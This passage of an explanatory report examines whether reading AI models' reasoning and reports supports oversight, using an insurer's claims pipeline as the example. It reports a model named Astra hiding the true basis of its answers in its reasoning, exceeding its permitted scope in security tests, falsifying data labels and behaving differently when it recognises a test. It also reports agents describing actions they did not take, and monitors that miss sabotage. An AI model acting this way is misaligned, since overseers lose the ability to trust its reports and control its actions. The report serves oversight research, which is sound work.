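Astra is also better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra described a mug on a sunlit desk and then answered a history question correctly. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could use unrelated text to hide reasoning that a task required, which fits the view of Emmons and colleagues.

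The most useful record depends on the behaviour. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage internal services while doing ordinary coding work, monitors that saw its actions detected the sabotage much more often than those that saw only its reasoning. A sensitive monitor with the full record detected almost all of it. On some health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on apparently independent grounds, much as the agents in the recall study did. Astra was more open in its final answers about using the opinion than GPT-5.6 Sol was.

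Even when a model's reasoning mentions a rule, the model may not follow it. The UK institute gave Astra simulated security challenges in which it appeared to have internet access by accident. In a subset of runs likely to tempt it beyond the task, its reasoning considered the permitted scope every time, but it still often attacked targets outside that scope.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, predicts that reading a model's reasoning will very probably stop serving its current purpose within a year. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers publish enough data to track the decline. Developers would give qualified outsiders access to the reasoning and report how readable it is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much the reasoning adds to monitoring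 actions alone. By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each covered some of these points but not all, and every point had been covered by at least one of them. Google, for example, described its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than earlier models but still legible and informative.

### Models that recognize a test

Tests of reports face a related problem, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo judged that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how well aligned Astra is, given the model's test awareness and the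 short time Apollo had for testing.

Signs of test awareness were less common when OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks, appearing in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether test awareness explained the improvement, OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs of it. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags.

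The insurer can run a similar check by repeating its analysis without the runs in which stage 3 wrote that a case looked artificial. This isn't conclusive, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Stage 3 may also call a case artificial more often when the report has been edited, and dropping those runs would then leave two groups of claims that are no longer comparable. Using real claims and plausible edits reduces the problem.

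### From private reasoning to reports

Findings about a model's reasoning only partly apply to reports, because whether a report is necessary depends on the scaffold's design as well as the task's difficulty. If stage 3 also receives the claim file, it may not need the report even for a difficult claim, so results from tasks that require written reasoning would be a poor guide.

Reports also tend to be further from the model's computation than raw reasoning is. Li and colleagues rank internal activity as closest to the computation, followed by raw reasoning, processed summaries and explanations written for users. Each step away can remove doubts and changes of mind, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For example, Stage 2 might consider in its reasoning whether the invoice date was a clerical error, decide that it wasn't, and leave this out of its report. A monitor that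 works well on raw reasoning could therefore do worse on reports.

In practice, though, the insurer may have only the reports. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI was giving customers summaries instead of raw reasoning in May 2026, and some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default.

An agent's reports of its actions need checking against the log. In a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out. Someone who read only the description would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

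### What human readers catch

Showing people more of an agent's work doesn't reliably help them find its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. They missed small but important errors when they saw a detailed list of its steps with summaries in between. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. At an insurer, that extra confidence could lead employees to check doubtful claims less carefully.

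People also judge reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that participants' trust in a model depended most on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Participants who spotted an error trusted the model much less, so the main difficulty was spotting it. Omissions were the hardest errors to find, partly because people assumed that a missing step was too obvious to mention. This makes risk reports hard to review, because their most serious fault may be an omission, such as a missing note from the plumber. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) likewise concludes that people misread models' reasoning.

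Readers may also assume that a later step will correct an error. Some participants in *When Should Users Check?* overlooked the step where an error began because the agent kept working and they assumed it would correct itself. An employee who knows that stage 3 receives the claim file might likewise let a doubtful risk report pass, expecting stage 3 to correct it.

AI assistance can make reviewers more productive but less critical. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for failures in a shopping assistant, with and without help from AI agents. The agents raised the average success rate of the participants' attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%. But participants often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change, so their approval added less scrutiny than it appeared to.

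The insurer can test how well its own employees catch errors by planting some in the reports. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a useful design, in which people had to locate one planted error in each of 42 pieces of reasoning, written in up to six formats, and identify its type. The insurer should plant omissions too, and give a comparison group the claim file and decision without the report to see whether the report helps.

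### An audit statement for the insurance system

Li and colleagues propose publishing a short statement with every claim about oversight. The statement would list the property claimed, the evidence examined, and whether each link in the argument is supported, unsupported or assumed. In their example, a university audits a tutoring assistant. The link between the assistant's written reasoning and its final answer is assumed, because nobody had edited the reasoning to see whether the answer changed.

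The insurer can check the equivalent link using the earlier test on 200 claims, in which reversing the reports moved 38 decisions towards the new recommendation and 6 away from it. Suppose stage 3 had originally agreed with the report on 170 of those claims. For these 170, the decision had to change to match the reversed report, and it did so in 38.

The insurer also gives reviewers 40 decisions that experts consider wrong, mixed with correct ones. One group of reviewers sees the report and another doesn't. The insurer's statement might read as follows, with all figures invented.

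| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Reversing a risk report's conclusion changes some of stage 3's decisions to match |
| System | The model version, prompts and settings in use on 1 December 2026, with stage 3 receiving the claim file and then the report |
| Test | 200 reports rewritten to support the opposite recommendation, with the claim files unchanged and stage 3 run once on each version |
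| Average effect | 16 percentage points towards the new recommendation (95% interval 10 to 22) |
| Edits that succeeded | 38 of 170, or 22% (95% interval 16% to 29%) |
| Noise floor | 8% of decisions changed when stage 3 ran again with the original report |
| Cases covered | Household water-damage claims below 10,000 euros, drawn at random from November 2026 |
| Not covered | Other claims, edits to a single fact, and corrections to reports that were wrong in the first place |
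| Use for detection | No benefit shown: reviewers found 20 of 40 wrong decisions with the report and 18 of 40 without it, a difference of 5 points (95% interval −17 to 27) |
| Use for explanation | Not established, because the insurer has not tested factors that the reports leave out |
| Test again after | A change to the model, prompts, settings, report format, order of the texts, information available to stage 3 or types of claim |

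The average effect is clearly greater than zero, so the insurer can correctly say that its reports influence decisions. But it shouldn't tell customers that a corrected report will settle their claim, because 78% of the edits that should have changed a decision didn't. To make that promise, the insurer would have to redesign the system and repeat the test.

The statement also goes out of date when the model changes, even if the insurer changes nothing else. GPT-6 Astra followed almost four times as large a share of instructions about reasoning as GPT-5.6 Sol did, at the length OpenAI compared. If an outside provider hosts the model and can update it without notice, the insurer should also test at regular intervals. A monthly test of 50 new claims would measure the average effect only to within about 12 percentage points, so it would detect only large changes.
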